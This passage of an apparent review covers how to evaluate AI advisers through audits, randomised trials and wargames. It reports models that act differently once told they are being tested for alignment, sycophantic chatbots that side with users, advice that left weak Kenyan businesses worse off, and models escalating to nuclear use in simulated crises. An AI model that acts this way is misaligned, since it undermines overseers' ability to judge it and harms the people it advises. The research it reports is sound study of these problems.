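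Ben Shoham and colleagues present the audit as a way to rank advisers, not as evidence of realised business impact, because they had no randomised experiment. A business might hire staff because it has just won a large customer, then grow because of that customer. If the accounts don't yet show the contract, the audit will attribute the growth to the hiring. The audit also leaves out much of what makes advice good or bad. A careful price rise and a reckless one would get the same score if both were matched to the same action and the businesses were in the same band. The reported confidence intervals cover variation between runs of each adviser but not errors in the estimated effects, so they make the ranking look more certain than it is.

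A developer could go further and train the adviser on the estimated effects themselves. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* that a model that maximises estimated value drifts towards treatments doctors rarely gave in similar cases, where the records can't verify the estimates. In their own system, a language model trained to imitate doctors proposes treatments and a separate model picks among them. The language model can choose from only 25 dose combinations, so the researchers can calculate the exact probability of each choice.

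Sepsis treatment also involves a new decision every four hours, and the weights for successive decisions multiply. If five decisions in a row each had a propensity of 0.2, that one patient's record gets a weight of 3,125. A negotiation or a military campaign would raise the same problem.

### Using the randomness in chatbots

A chatbot may give different recommendations when asked the same question twice. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose using this randomness as a source of small experiments. The operator logs the answer a user saw, another answer the user could have seen, and the relative probability of the two. With enough users, researchers can estimate the effect of a feature of the answers, such as friendliness, even if unrecorded facts about the users influence both the answers and the results.

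An evaluator could treat "recommends expansion" as the feature. The method would then estimate the combined effect of receiving that recommendation and whatever else tends to appear in such answers, not the effect of expanding. It would also yield little for models that nearly always favour the same strategy, as those in the Esade study did, because few pairs of answers would differ on this feature.

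### When users choose their own adviser

Comparing AI advisers by their logged ratings is also a problem because users often choose which model to ask. A reader who likes brevity may pick a model known for short summaries and then rate it highly. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) addresses this by combining a large log, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a simulator that reruns each model on stored prompts.

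The experiment shows how users rate a given output when they haven't chosen the model. The simulator shows what each model would have written, and the average expected rating of those outputs is the model's value. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that, under their assumptions, the experiment and the simulator are enough to estimate this value. The log can only make the estimate more precise.

How much the log helps depends on the size of the experiment. In a test on news summaries with 2,000 log entries and 20 randomised ratings, the best method using the log chose models that fell 0.0128 short of the best available, on a scale from 0 to 1. The shortfall was 0.0170 with the experiment alone. With 200 randomised ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121. The researchers built both the log and the experiment by resampling stored summaries, and they recommend a live randomised test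 before any deployment.

The proof assumes that the stored prompt contains everything about the user that affects the output. This assumption fails in long conversations, where the user's replies shape what the model writes next, and people often seek strategic advice this way. Rerunning a model also shows only what it would have advised, since nobody can rerun a decision such as a merger to see how the rejected option would have turned out.

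### What has to be true, and where it fails

The argument from past records to the value of new advice has four premises:

1. The records contain everything that influenced both the choice and the result.
2. Decision-makers sometimes chose each option in each kind of case.
3. The options still work as they did when people made the recorded choices.
4. One decision-maker's choice doesn't affect another's results.

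If all four hold and there are enough cases, the weighted results show what following the advice would have achieved on average.

The estimates for the 200 firms depend heavily on assuming that the records are complete. Suppose the 20 strong firms that held did so because each knew it was about to lose a major customer. The other 80 strong firms might then have made 11 by holding instead of the 10 they made by expanding, and the evaluator couldn't tell this from the accounts. If the evaluator assumes nothing about why firms chose as they did, and only that profits lie between −10 and 10, "always expand" could be worth anything from −1.4 to 8.6 and "always hold" anything from −3.6 to 6.4, so the records alone can't establish which policy is better.

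A merger violates this premise first. The buyer's managers have seen the target's books and know who else is bidding, and boards turn down deals for reasons that aren't in any database. There may be enough overlap for small acquisitions, which are common, but hardly any for a merger between the two largest firms in an industry. Rivals may also respond by cutting prices or merging themselves. An AI adviser used by many companies could cause such reactions on its own. If it told every strong firm to expand, the extra capacity might wipe out the profit of 10 that made expansion look attractive.

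Records of past treaties often lack information about what governments intended. Governments may sign mainly the agreements they already mean to keep, in which case their compliance is weak evidence of the treaty's effect. Treaties are also meant to change what other countries do, so the value of an arms-control agreement to one state depends on whether its rival signs. An evaluator can allow for this by counting each agreement, rather than each signatory, as one case, but that leaves far fewer cases.

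A *war* violates all four premises. Leaders rely on secret intelligence to make decisions, and some attacks are so serious that almost every government fights back, so there is little record of the alternative. New weapons make old campaigns a poor guide, and the enemy chooses its response after seeing what the other side does. Records are more useful for decisions that recur often within a war, such as which road a supply convoy should take, though the enemy may still watch the roads and respond to those choices.

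## Randomised trials of business and management advice

Records of past decisions can mislead when they leave out why firms chose as they did. In a randomised trial, researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random which firms to offer an adviser, then comparing how those firms and the rest perform. Firms about to win a large customer should be about equally common in both groups, even if the researchers have no record of the contract.

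In potential-outcomes notation, a trial estimates the average of *Y(D(1)) − Y(D(0))*, the effect of having the adviser on the result. It doesn't estimate *Y(a) − Y(b)*, the difference in results between two options. A trial can therefore show that an adviser is worth having without showing that any one recommendation was right.

### The effect of an offer

Suppose researchers randomly choose 100 of 200 shops and offer their owners an AI adviser, but only 60 of those owners ever use it.

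| | Shops | Average monthly profit |
|---|---|---|
| No offer | 100 | 100 |
| Offer, adviser used | 60 | 109 |
| Offer, adviser ignored | 40 | 94 |

The shops with the offer average 103 (0.6 × 109 + 0.4 × 94), which is 3 more than the shops without it. This difference is the *intention-to-treat* effect, which counts every shop in the group the lottery assigned it to, even if the owner never opened the app. Comparing users with non-users would overstate the gain, because most of the difference of 15 between them arises from the owners who try new tools already earning more.

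If the offer changes nothing for the 40 owners who ignore it, the whole gain must come from the 60 who use it, so their average gain is 3/0.6 = 5. This assumption would fail if, say, the researchers' reminders led a non-user to rethink her prices.

Even the average gain of 5 per user may combine the effects of good and bad advice. Perhaps 30 users ran a promotion that the adviser suggested and lost 10 each, while the other 30 followed a suggestion to find a cheaper supplier and gained 20 each. The trial can't show whether those suggestions caused the losses and gains, because the owners chose which ones to act on. To measure the effect of recommending a promotion, researchers would have to randomise that recommendation.

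### Consultants in Indian textile plants

Bloom, Eifert and colleagues tested human advice by giving free management consulting to randomly chosen textile plants in India (*Does Management Matter?*, 2013). The experiment ran from 2008 to 2010 and involved 28 plants in 17 firms (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, *Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2018). Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years the firms that received the consulting had opened more plants.

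Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, lists some of the intermediate results. Quality defects fell by about a third, inventory fell by about a sixth, and annual profits rose by about $325,000. The consulting cost $75,000 per plant at a reduced rate.

Consultants also diagnosed the control plants' problems and recommended changes, at a cost of $20,000 per plant, but didn't help carry them out. These plants typically didn't adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings. The 17% is therefore mostly a return on help with implementation. A list of suggestions from an AI system is closer to what the control plants received.

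An AI adviser might still help with another possible obstacle, firms' unfamiliarity with management practices. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* reports that many firms had never heard of practices such as standard operating procedures. It calls lack of information the most likely reason they hadn't adopted them, though it describes the evidence as speculative.

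When Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) went back nine years after the experiment, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. The control plants had also dropped many of theirs, and a co-author wrote on the World Bank's Development Impact blog that the remaining gap between the two groups was 19.7 percentage points. The effect on the business is less clear. The treated firms had more looms and fewer workers, but neither change was statistically significant. With only 17 firms, a long-run effect on business results would have to be very large to detect.

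### A GPT-4 adviser for Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of an AI adviser with 640 small businesses. The researchers recruited the owners in 2023 through Facebook advertisements that didn't mention AI. The median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year, and the businesses included poultry farms, fast-food stalls and internet cafés.

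The researchers randomly chose 322 business owners to get free use of an AI assistant on WhatsApp. They instructed the assistant, which ran on GPT-4, to answer questions with three to five practical suggestions that an owner with little money could carry out. More than 85% of the chosen owners used it at least once.

The other 318 owners got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization, which served as a placebo. Otis and colleagues expected hardly anyone to read the guides, and hardly anyone mentioned them afterwards. Because both groups received some help and regular reminders, a difference in reported profits is less likely to come from gratitude to the researchers or from being prompted to think harder about the business.

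Over the next two months, the owners reported their revenue and profits in four surveys, and the researchers combined the answers into one index. The assistant's estimated average effect on the index was an increase of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. The trial therefore detected no average effect, but it doesn't rule one out.

Small businesses' profits vary so much that small gains are hard to detect. In the control group, monthly profits averaged about 25,700 shillings after the trial began, with a standard deviation of about 27,900. With only one survey and no earlier figures, the researchers would have needed roughly 7,400 businesses in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5% gain. They reduced the number needed by surveying owners three times before random assignment and four times after it, but they could still have missed a gain of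 a few per cent.

Before the lottery, the researchers registered a plan to compare owners whose businesses were performing above the median with those below it. In the published version of the paper, Otis and colleagues report that the assistant made the weaker businesses nearly 10% worse off, while the stronger ones may have gained over 15%. A gain of that size would match those from good human training programmes, at a cost of a few dollars per owner instead of hundreds.

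The evidence for the harm is firmer than the evidence for the benefit. After adjusting for having tested several effects, Otis and colleagues give a p-value of 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect.)

### Which suggestions the owners acted on

Strong and weak owners asked the assistant similar questions and got similar suggestions. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict from an owner's messages whether the owner was strong or weak, and it was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

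When describing later what they had changed, weak owners with the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising 12 percentage points more often than weak owners without it. Strong owners with the assistant described more specific changes, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power during blackouts. Otis and colleagues conclude that strong owners were better at picking out the useful suggestions.

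That is plausible, but the researchers found it by exploring the texts afterwards, and they had randomised the assistant, not the discounts. The explanation also doesn't fit their own figures neatly. Among owners without the assistant, 55% of the strong ones mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 41% of the weak ones. The assistant raised the weak owners' share to about 53%, close to the share for strong owners without it.

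Discounts may therefore not be bad advice in general. A business with healthy margins can perhaps afford a price cut that would badly hurt a struggling one. If so, the adviser's mistake was suggesting discounts without first finding out enough about the business.

A developer who judged the assistant by how much people used it would have missed the harm, because among owners who used it, those with weak businesses sent more messages on average (18.7) than those with strong ones (15.5). Rewarding a model for average profit would be better, but it could still reinforce advice that hurts weak businesses. Suppose a weak business makes a profit of 8,000 shillings a month and a strong one makes 30,000. A model that lowers the first profit by 10% and raises the second by 15% adds 3,700 shillings in total, so training would favour it over a model that changed neither. The developer would have to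 score the two groups separately to notice the problem.

### Managers who plan with AI agents

*Aristotle*, a system developed at Bocconi University in Milan, is designed specifically for strategy. Its several AI agents, each a language model with its own instructions, help a manager set out why a strategy should work and then test that reasoning. *Beyond Black Boxes* describes an experiment from December 2024 with a reduced version, in which one agent directed each question to one of two others.

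The researchers recruited 976 managers online and asked each to plan a profitable start-up that would halve restaurants' food waste within five years. The managers then revised their plans alone, with GPT-4o in an ordinary chat window, or with Aristotle, which also ran on GPT-4o. Two experts scored the original and revised plans without knowing who had used AI.

| Change relative to managers working alone | GPT-4o | Aristotle |
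|---|---|---|
| Managers' own estimate of the chance of success | +1.7 points | +3.3 points |
| Experts' estimate of the chance of success | +6.2 points | −0.9 points (not significant) |
| Experts' score for quality, from 1 to 5 | +0.26 | −0.03 (not significant) |

On average, Aristotle made managers more optimistic about plans that the experts thought were no better. The effect was strongest among the 113 participants with doctorates, whose own estimates rose by 8.4 points with no clear gain in quality.

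The 184 managers with at least ten years' experience did better, and the experts' score for their plans rose by 0.42 with Aristotle. *Beyond Black Boxes* describes this as an improvement without inflated confidence, but these managers' confidence in their plans also rose, by 0.39 on a seven-point scale, more than in the whole sample. The quality gain is only just statistically significant, and the researchers tested many outcomes in several subgroups, so it may not replicate.

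Because the researchers assigned the tools at random, they can be fairly sure that GPT-4o caused the higher scores. But nobody founded the companies, so the experiment can't show whether the higher-scoring plans would have made more money or saved more food.

### A trial with a real acquisition

Bocconi researchers have since registered a trial that uses a real decision. They planned to have at least 400 managers in medical technology and biotechnology assess an acquisition that the drug company Biogen announced in September 2025. One group would have only web search, another would also have ChatGPT running GPT-5.4, and the third would also have Aristotle. The managers would recommend for or against the purchase, name the most they would pay and estimate the chance of success. The researchers scheduled the sessions for April and May 2026.

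Their original plan made experts' ratings of the reasoning a main outcome. The revised plan instead gives each manager a *Brier score*, the squared gap between the probability the manager stated and what happened (1 for success, 0 for failure). The main test is whether, within 36 months of the deal's closing, the acquired business meets seven objectives the board identified, so those results can't arrive before the last quarter of 2028.

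A real result is much better evidence than a rating, but there is only one deal. If it succeeds, a manager who gave it a 70% chance scores 0.09 and one who gave it 60% scores 0.16, where lower is better. If it fails, they score 0.49 and 0.36. The more optimistic group will tend to look better informed if the deal goes well, and the food-waste experiment suggests that AI makes managers more optimistic. Having seven objectives helps only somewhat, because they all depend on how the same business does.

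### Trials with newer models

The Kenyan trial ended in November 2023 but was not published in a journal until 2026, according to *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of the field. By then, owners could use far more capable models than GPT-4. A current model might ask about margins before suggesting a discount, or it might give the same generic advice more persuasively.

*Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial that could help to settle this. Half of 332 entrepreneurs in Kampala have a customised language model as a mentor for a year from November 2025, and the researchers are tracking sales, profits and business practices. The trial runs until the end of 2027. It has about half as many businesses as the trial in Kenya, so it may well miss all but a large effect.

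Kim, Kim and Koning's *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), a working paper, reports a trial in which some of 515 high-growth start-ups received information about how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. These start-ups found 44% more uses for AI than the control group and earned 1.9 times the revenue. Unlike the results from the Indian plants that received only a diagnosis, this trial's results show that information alone can change a firm's performance, but they don't show how well AI systems advise. Start-ups' revenues also vary widely, so a few big successes can greatly raise an average.

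### From food stalls to grand strategy

A critic can fairly object that running a food stall in Nairobi has little in common with deciding on sanctions in a cabinet, and that researchers cannot randomly assign AI advisers to a large sample of cabinets during a missile crisis.

Defenders of trials can reply that some of the findings are about how people behave and could apply to larger organisations. If weak performers choose badly from a list of suggestions, a struggling ministry may do so too. Large organisations can also randomise their smaller decisions. A ministry with 200 local offices could offer an AI adviser to half of them and compare the results. This would be good evidence about running local offices but weak evidence about sanctions, where the adviser must anticipate an opponent, so the critic is mostly right about grand strategy.

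Researchers have better answers to the objection that models change faster than trials finish. They can keep a lottery running and switch to newer models as they appear, so that each new group of owners tests a current one. This is affordable when an assistant costs a few dollars per owner. They can also put the stored Kenyan questions to a newer model and check whether it still recommends discounts so readily, although this wouldn't show what owners would do with the advice. Trials would still have to wait for results from the businesses, because a better model doesn't make customers respond to a new menu any sooner.

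### When every competitor has the same adviser

Trials can also overstate the value of advice if one firm's gain is another's loss. One owner in the Kenyan trial, who ran a fast-food stall beside a minibus terminus, asked how to get ahead of the similar stalls around it. The assistant's suggestions included a loyalty scheme.

Suppose the scheme would bring the stall 15 extra customers a day, ten from neighbouring stalls and five who would otherwise have eaten at home. A trial that gives the assistant to this stall alone would measure a gain of 15. If every stall at the terminus starts a loyalty scheme, each loses as many customers to its neighbours as it wins from them, so it gains only the five and has to pay for the free meals.

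Otis and colleagues think it unlikely that the strong businesses in their trial took customers from the weak ones, because the participants were spread across Kenya. But rivals outside the trial may have lost customers, and nobody surveyed them. The researchers say that widespread use of AI could push prices and profits down or spread good practices, but that they can't tell which from their experiment.

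Researchers could randomly assign whole towns, giving the assistant to every stall in some towns and to none in others. The comparison would then include any business that stalls take from one another. The trial would need many more stalls, because stalls in the same town tend to do well or badly together. Kenya has enough towns for this, but aircraft manufacturers compete in a single world market, so researchers would have no separate market to use as a control.

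## Trials of advice on personal life decisions

Randomised trials are easier for personal decisions because there are far more people deciding whether to leave a job or a partner than there are aircraft manufacturers, and one couple's break-up rarely affects how another's turns out. The quantity to estimate is still *Y(D(1)) − Y(D(0))*, but *Y* is now how a person's life goes over several years. If a nurse asks a chatbot whether to quit her job, the effect of the advice is the difference between how her life goes after she receives it and how it would have gone without the advice.

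### Letting a coin decide

The Kenyan researchers randomised access to an adviser, but Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, randomised the recommendation. In 2013 he opened a website where people who couldn't decide whether to make a change could toss a virtual coin. In about a year they made 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about breaking up. Heads generally meant making the change, and tails meant not making it for at least two months. Levitt surveyed the participants after two and six months.

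At two months, about 63% of those who replied had followed the coin toss, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored it. The toss had less influence on decisions that outside raters considered important, where people who got heads were about 11 percentage points more likely to have made the change than people who got tails.

Six months after tossing a coin on an important decision, people who got heads were about 0.24 points happier on a ten-point scale than people who got tails. If the coin affected happiness only by changing decisions, the average gain for the people it swayed can be estimated by dividing 0.24 by their share, 0.112, as was done for the shops offered an AI adviser. The result is about 2.15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.9 to 3.4. At two months the estimate was only 0.55 points, not clearly different from zero. For quitting a job, the six-month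 estimate was 5.2 points, but the interval runs from about 0.7 to 9.7, nearly the whole scale.

### Why the result covers only the undecided

Some people will quit and others will stay, whichever way the coin lands. The coin flip puts equal shares of these people in the heads and tails groups, so they cancel out of the comparison. The comparison therefore measures the effect of quitting on people who would quit after heads but stay after tails. These people were nearly indifferent between the options and willing to let a coin decide.

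Levitt wanted to study people who were nearly indifferent between their options, because forcing random couples to divorce would reveal little about couples who are already considering it. But a chatbot can also persuade people who are far from indifferent, such as a contented employee it talks into resigning, and the coin study gives no indication of how those decisions will turn out.

Levitt also recruited most of the participants through media linked to Freakonomics, his popular economics brand, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. Among those who hadn't named a friend for Levitt to survey too, only 58% completed any follow-up survey.

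In the working-paper version, Levitt (2016) used the friends' answers to look for bias. Among participants whose friends described them as happier than average, 83% of those who had made an important change answered the six-month survey, compared with 68% of those who hadn't. Levitt estimated that this gap exaggerates the difference in happiness between changers and non-changers by about 20%. The gap doesn't necessarily distort the comparison of heads with tails, and Levitt found no sign that happy people who got heads were especially likely to reply. But too few friends answered for him to repeat the 2.15-point estimate using their ratings instead of the participants' own.

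### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,302 British adults each had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the trial. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the model had different instructions in each group. A ninth group talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

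By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Even when a language model rated the advice as high-stakes, more than 60% said they had followed it. The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to their starting scores. At follow-up the gap was 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher.

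People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true of the hobby group. Followers may have been more willing to change their lives, or more eager to give the researchers good news.

The trial compares two kinds of conversation with a chatbot rather than advised people with unadvised ones, because the model also gave suggestions to the hobby group. Two or three weeks is also too short for a career change to succeed or fail.

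The figure of 75.6% also depends on people's own reports of what they did. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) measured a choice directly. Most of its 572 participants talked to ChatGPT-5.5, another person or nobody, then decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. The other participants served as the human advisers. The money was real, and neither kind of advice changed how people split it. A donation is very different from a health worry, so Luettgau's participants may still have been telling the truth, but a longer trial should check behaviour directly where possible.

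### The trials of 2026

Newer trials have also been short. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with a model every day for five days. All of them used AI, and the groups differed only in what information the model had about them. Most of the changes over the five days, such as in how close people felt to the model, came from repeated use rather than personalisation.

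Two trials about careers show how hard it is to choose an outcome to measure. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyses an experiment in which people reflected on their careers either with a GPT-4o agent or in a written journal. Those who used the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. Whether that helped or harmed them depends on how good the plans were, which the questionnaires can't show. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) tested an AI coach that helped people set career goals for the next month. Progress is easier to interpret than commitment, but people can also make quick progress towards a job that is wrong for them.

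Apps designed for well-being may do better than general chatbots. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports some benefits from Flourish, one such app, but describes its evidence as preliminary and does not establish whether the benefits last.

### What follow-up surveys can miss

Ratings given on the day of the advice are easy to collect but may have little to do with later results. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular Reddit replies, judging only the text. Even two months may be too early to judge a decision. Among Levitt's participants, whether people said at two months that their decision had been correct correlated only 0.10 with their happiness at six months. Happiness at two months predicted it much better, with a correlation of 0.47.

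People also justify their choices. At two months, people who had made an important change because of the coin toss were much more likely to say they had decided correctly, although they weren't clearly happier. They may have foreseen benefits that arrived later, or been persuading themselves that a painful break-up was worth it. Friends could have given a second opinion on the decision, but Levitt asked them only about the participant's general happiness, and he says he regrets this.

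Over longer periods, many participants drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI and contacted them again after about a year, when only 439 (37.1%) completed the second survey. Such losses can make advice appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose that in both groups of a trial, half the people rate their lives at 8 and half at 6, so the true average is 7 in each. In the control group, 60% of the satisfied people and 60% of the dissatisfied people reply, and the average stays at 7. In the advised group, 75% of the satisfied people reply but only 45% of the dissatisfied, perhaps because they are embarrassed about having listened to a chatbot. The average among those who reply is then 7.25. Comparing response rates wouldn't reveal the problem, because the rate is 60% in both groups.

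The advice may also affect people who never consulted the model. When participants left their partners, Levitt didn't ask the partners how they were doing. If leaving raises one person's satisfaction by one point and lowers the partner's by two, the advice will look successful in a survey of users. This especially matters for chatbots that tend to side with the user even over harmful conduct, a tendency that HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports from a study in *Science*.

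### When the choice changes the chooser

Even perfect data on both options might not settle whether the advice was good, because some decisions change what a person wants. Paul (2015), a philosopher, argues in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting* that nobody can rationally choose whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. Paul calls parenthood a *transformative experience* because people can't know what it is like until they have had it, and it often changes their preferences.

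Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman focused on her career asks an AI system whether to have a child.

| When she is asked | Her rating of having a child | Her rating of staying childless |
|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 4 | 7 |
| Years later, if she has a child | 9 | 3 |
| Years later, if she stays childless | 4 | 8 |

She later prefers whichever option she takes, so either recommendation would look like a success in a follow-up survey. Comparing the 9 with the 8 doesn't help, because each comes from a different set of preferences. The philosopher Bykvist asks which self to consult, the career-driven one who is choosing or the family-oriented one she may become.

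*Expecting the Unexpected* replies that new experiences resemble familiar ones, which gives people partial knowledge that is often enough to assign reasonable probabilities to how much they would value a new experience, and so to choose sensibly. Someone who has looked after a niece, for example, knows something about parenthood. Paul answers, in *Transformative experiences* (2015), a discussion with Paul Bloom, that babysitting doesn't create the parent-child attachment that changes what a person wants.

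Another reply is to rely on testimony from people who have already made the choice. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) imagines Dracula offering someone the chance to become a vampire. His minions all recommend it, but they are already vampires. In answering critics, Paul (2019) adds that a woman who hears that motherhood will make her happier still doesn't know what it will be like.

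An evaluator can accept much of this and still use data. A passage quoted in Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* shows that Paul objects to choosing by imagining the outcome, but not to every way of choosing. A trial records how parents fare, so it doesn't require anyone to imagine parenthood. The change in preferences is harder to deal with, because the parents who fill in the survey already have the new preferences. Paul proposes that people ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like, but this gives an evaluator little to score afterwards.

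The practical course is to record what people want before they choose, then score the result by both their earlier and their later preferences. If the two scores disagree, more data will not settle which should count. Earlier preferences should arguably take priority when the scores are used to train a model, because a model rewarded for later satisfaction could score well by changing what people want. Chatbots can change what people want even without that reward. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day randomised trial in which daily conversations with ChatGPT shifted whom people preferred to talk to about personal issues. However, earlier preferences may rest on ignorance, as when someone dreads retirement and then loves it.

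Levitt's study didn't measure the effects of having a child, although 415 people tossed a coin about whether to have one. His last survey came six months later, before a baby conceived after the toss would normally have been born.

### A workable long-run trial

A trial could deal with many of these problems as follows:

1. Researchers recruit adults who face a specific decision within three months. Each records the options, which way they lean and what they want from the next two years, and names a friend and the person whom the decision will affect most.
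2. A lottery gives half of them an AI adviser. The others get the same surveys but no adviser, and may still ask anyone they like.
3. The researchers register life satisfaction after two years as the main outcome. They also register progress towards the person's original aims, earnings from tax records, and ratings by the friend and the other person affected.
4. They pay participants for every survey and analyse the results by intention to treat.

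The number of people needed depends on how large an effect the adviser is likely to have. Suppose it changes one decision in ten, about as many as Levitt's coin did on important questions, and each change raises life satisfaction by half a standard deviation on average. The difference between the groups is then *d* = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level, each group needs

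*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*² = 15.7/0.0025 ≈ 6,280

Adjusting for each person's satisfaction before the trial would reduce this to about 4,900. That assumes answers given two years apart correlate as strongly as those in Levitt's two surveys, which they may not. If 80% of participants stay to the end, the researchers must recruit about 6,100 per group; if only 37% stay, they must recruit about 13,200. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 per group, but they were looking for an effect six times as large.

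Many people in the control group will also ask a public chatbot. If 40% do and get the same benefit, the difference shrinks to 0.03. The trial then needs 2.8 times as many people, or about 17,000 per group with 80% staying.

Researchers could test the recommendations separately from the adviser's persuasiveness by using a coin toss again. The AI system would seal its recommendation, and a participant who was nearly indifferent would then toss a coin without seeing the recommendation. If the system gives good advice, people whose coin matched the sealed recommendation should end up better off on average than those whose coin did not. With Levitt's rate of compliance and the same half-point gain in standard deviations, this would take about 5,200 people per group before allowing for dropouts. Researchers would have to exclude decisions in which one option is dangerous, such as returning to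 a violent partner.

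## Wargames and crisis exercises

Researchers who can't run a trial during a real crisis can invent a crisis, assign roles and replay it as often as they like. In a *wargame*, players on opposing sides make decisions in an imaginary conflict, and a rulebook or an umpire determines what happens next. In a *tabletop exercise*, which is usually looser, participants discuss how they would respond as a facilitator introduces new events, and there is often no opposing team. In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) distinguish games used to train people from games used to answer a question. They note that nuclear strategists have long relied on gaming because no two states have ever fought a nuclear war.

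In a game, one team can try sanctions while another starts from the same point and tries talks. If *G* measures how a side does in the game, the evaluator can observe both *G(a)* and *G(b)*, whereas in the real world only one option is tried. The game results can stand in for the real outcomes, *Y(a)* and *Y(b)*, as long as the option that does better in the game would also do better in the world.

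To evaluate advice, researchers have to test whether the recommended option does better than the alternative against an opponent who is trying to defeat it. Few experiments with AI do this. Most observe how a model behaves as a player, or compare its choices with people's. These experiments can show whether a model launches missiles in a game or chooses much as officers do, which is useful to know, but they don't show whether its choices were good.

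### How models behave as players

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early and much-cited experiment. In each simulation, one language model ran eight fictional nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. A separate model summarised the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran ten simulations of each combination.

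They measured the results with an escalation score, which adds up points for each nation's actions in a turn:

| Type of action | Points |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

No model showed statistically significant de-escalation in any scenario. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. These models are long out of date, but the score still illustrates how hard it is to measure good conduct in a game. GPT-4 averaged 9.78 in the same scenario, entirely from nonviolent moves. Llama-2-Chat averaged only 4.44, even though it took about six violent actions per simulation and occasionally used nuclear weapons.

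The score also does not measure what a nation achieves. A nation that deters an invasion by posturing gets 4 points, while one that makes a conciliatory gesture and is then invaded gets −2. A developer who trained an adviser to keep the score low would teach it to avoid certain actions, whether or not they worked.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put newer models in charge of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six between each pair of models and one by each model against itself. Every turn, each side assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

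Press accounts have mixed up the results, which Payne reports both by game and by model:

| | All 21 games, either side | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 95% | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 76% | 64% | 36% | 29% |

The first column includes every game in which at least one side took the step, so its figures are higher than most of those for individual models. Both sides signalled in 95% of games, but Panda and Reddie mistakenly report this as the share in which at least one side signalled.

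The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, and the game's rule for random accidents escalated it to all-out war. Readers who see only the final result could easily blame GPT-5.2 for choosing all-out war.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and rarely used nuclear weapons in such games. With a deadline, it won six out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons every time. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the accompanying scenarios. Even so, an evaluator who had watched only the games without deadlines would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was a cautious adviser.

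A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, given forecasts of casualties, costs, public support and the chance of success. The average rating was 20.72. With one added sentence describing this as a test of alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.29, and every model's own average fell too.

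The sentence also changed which forecast influenced the models most, from the chance of success (17 of the 20 models) to civilian casualties (12 of the 20). Chupilkin acknowledges that the sentence was unusually direct, and there was no opponent to respond. But if a game's instructions make clear that it is a safety test, the model may behave differently than it would in ordinary use by a defence ministry.

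### Comparing models with people

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same crisis to national security experts and to language models. The 107 experts, in 21 teams, advised an American president on a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. (Another version of the paper reports 214 participants in 48 teams.) GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played separate games, simulating whole teams of experts and their discussions.

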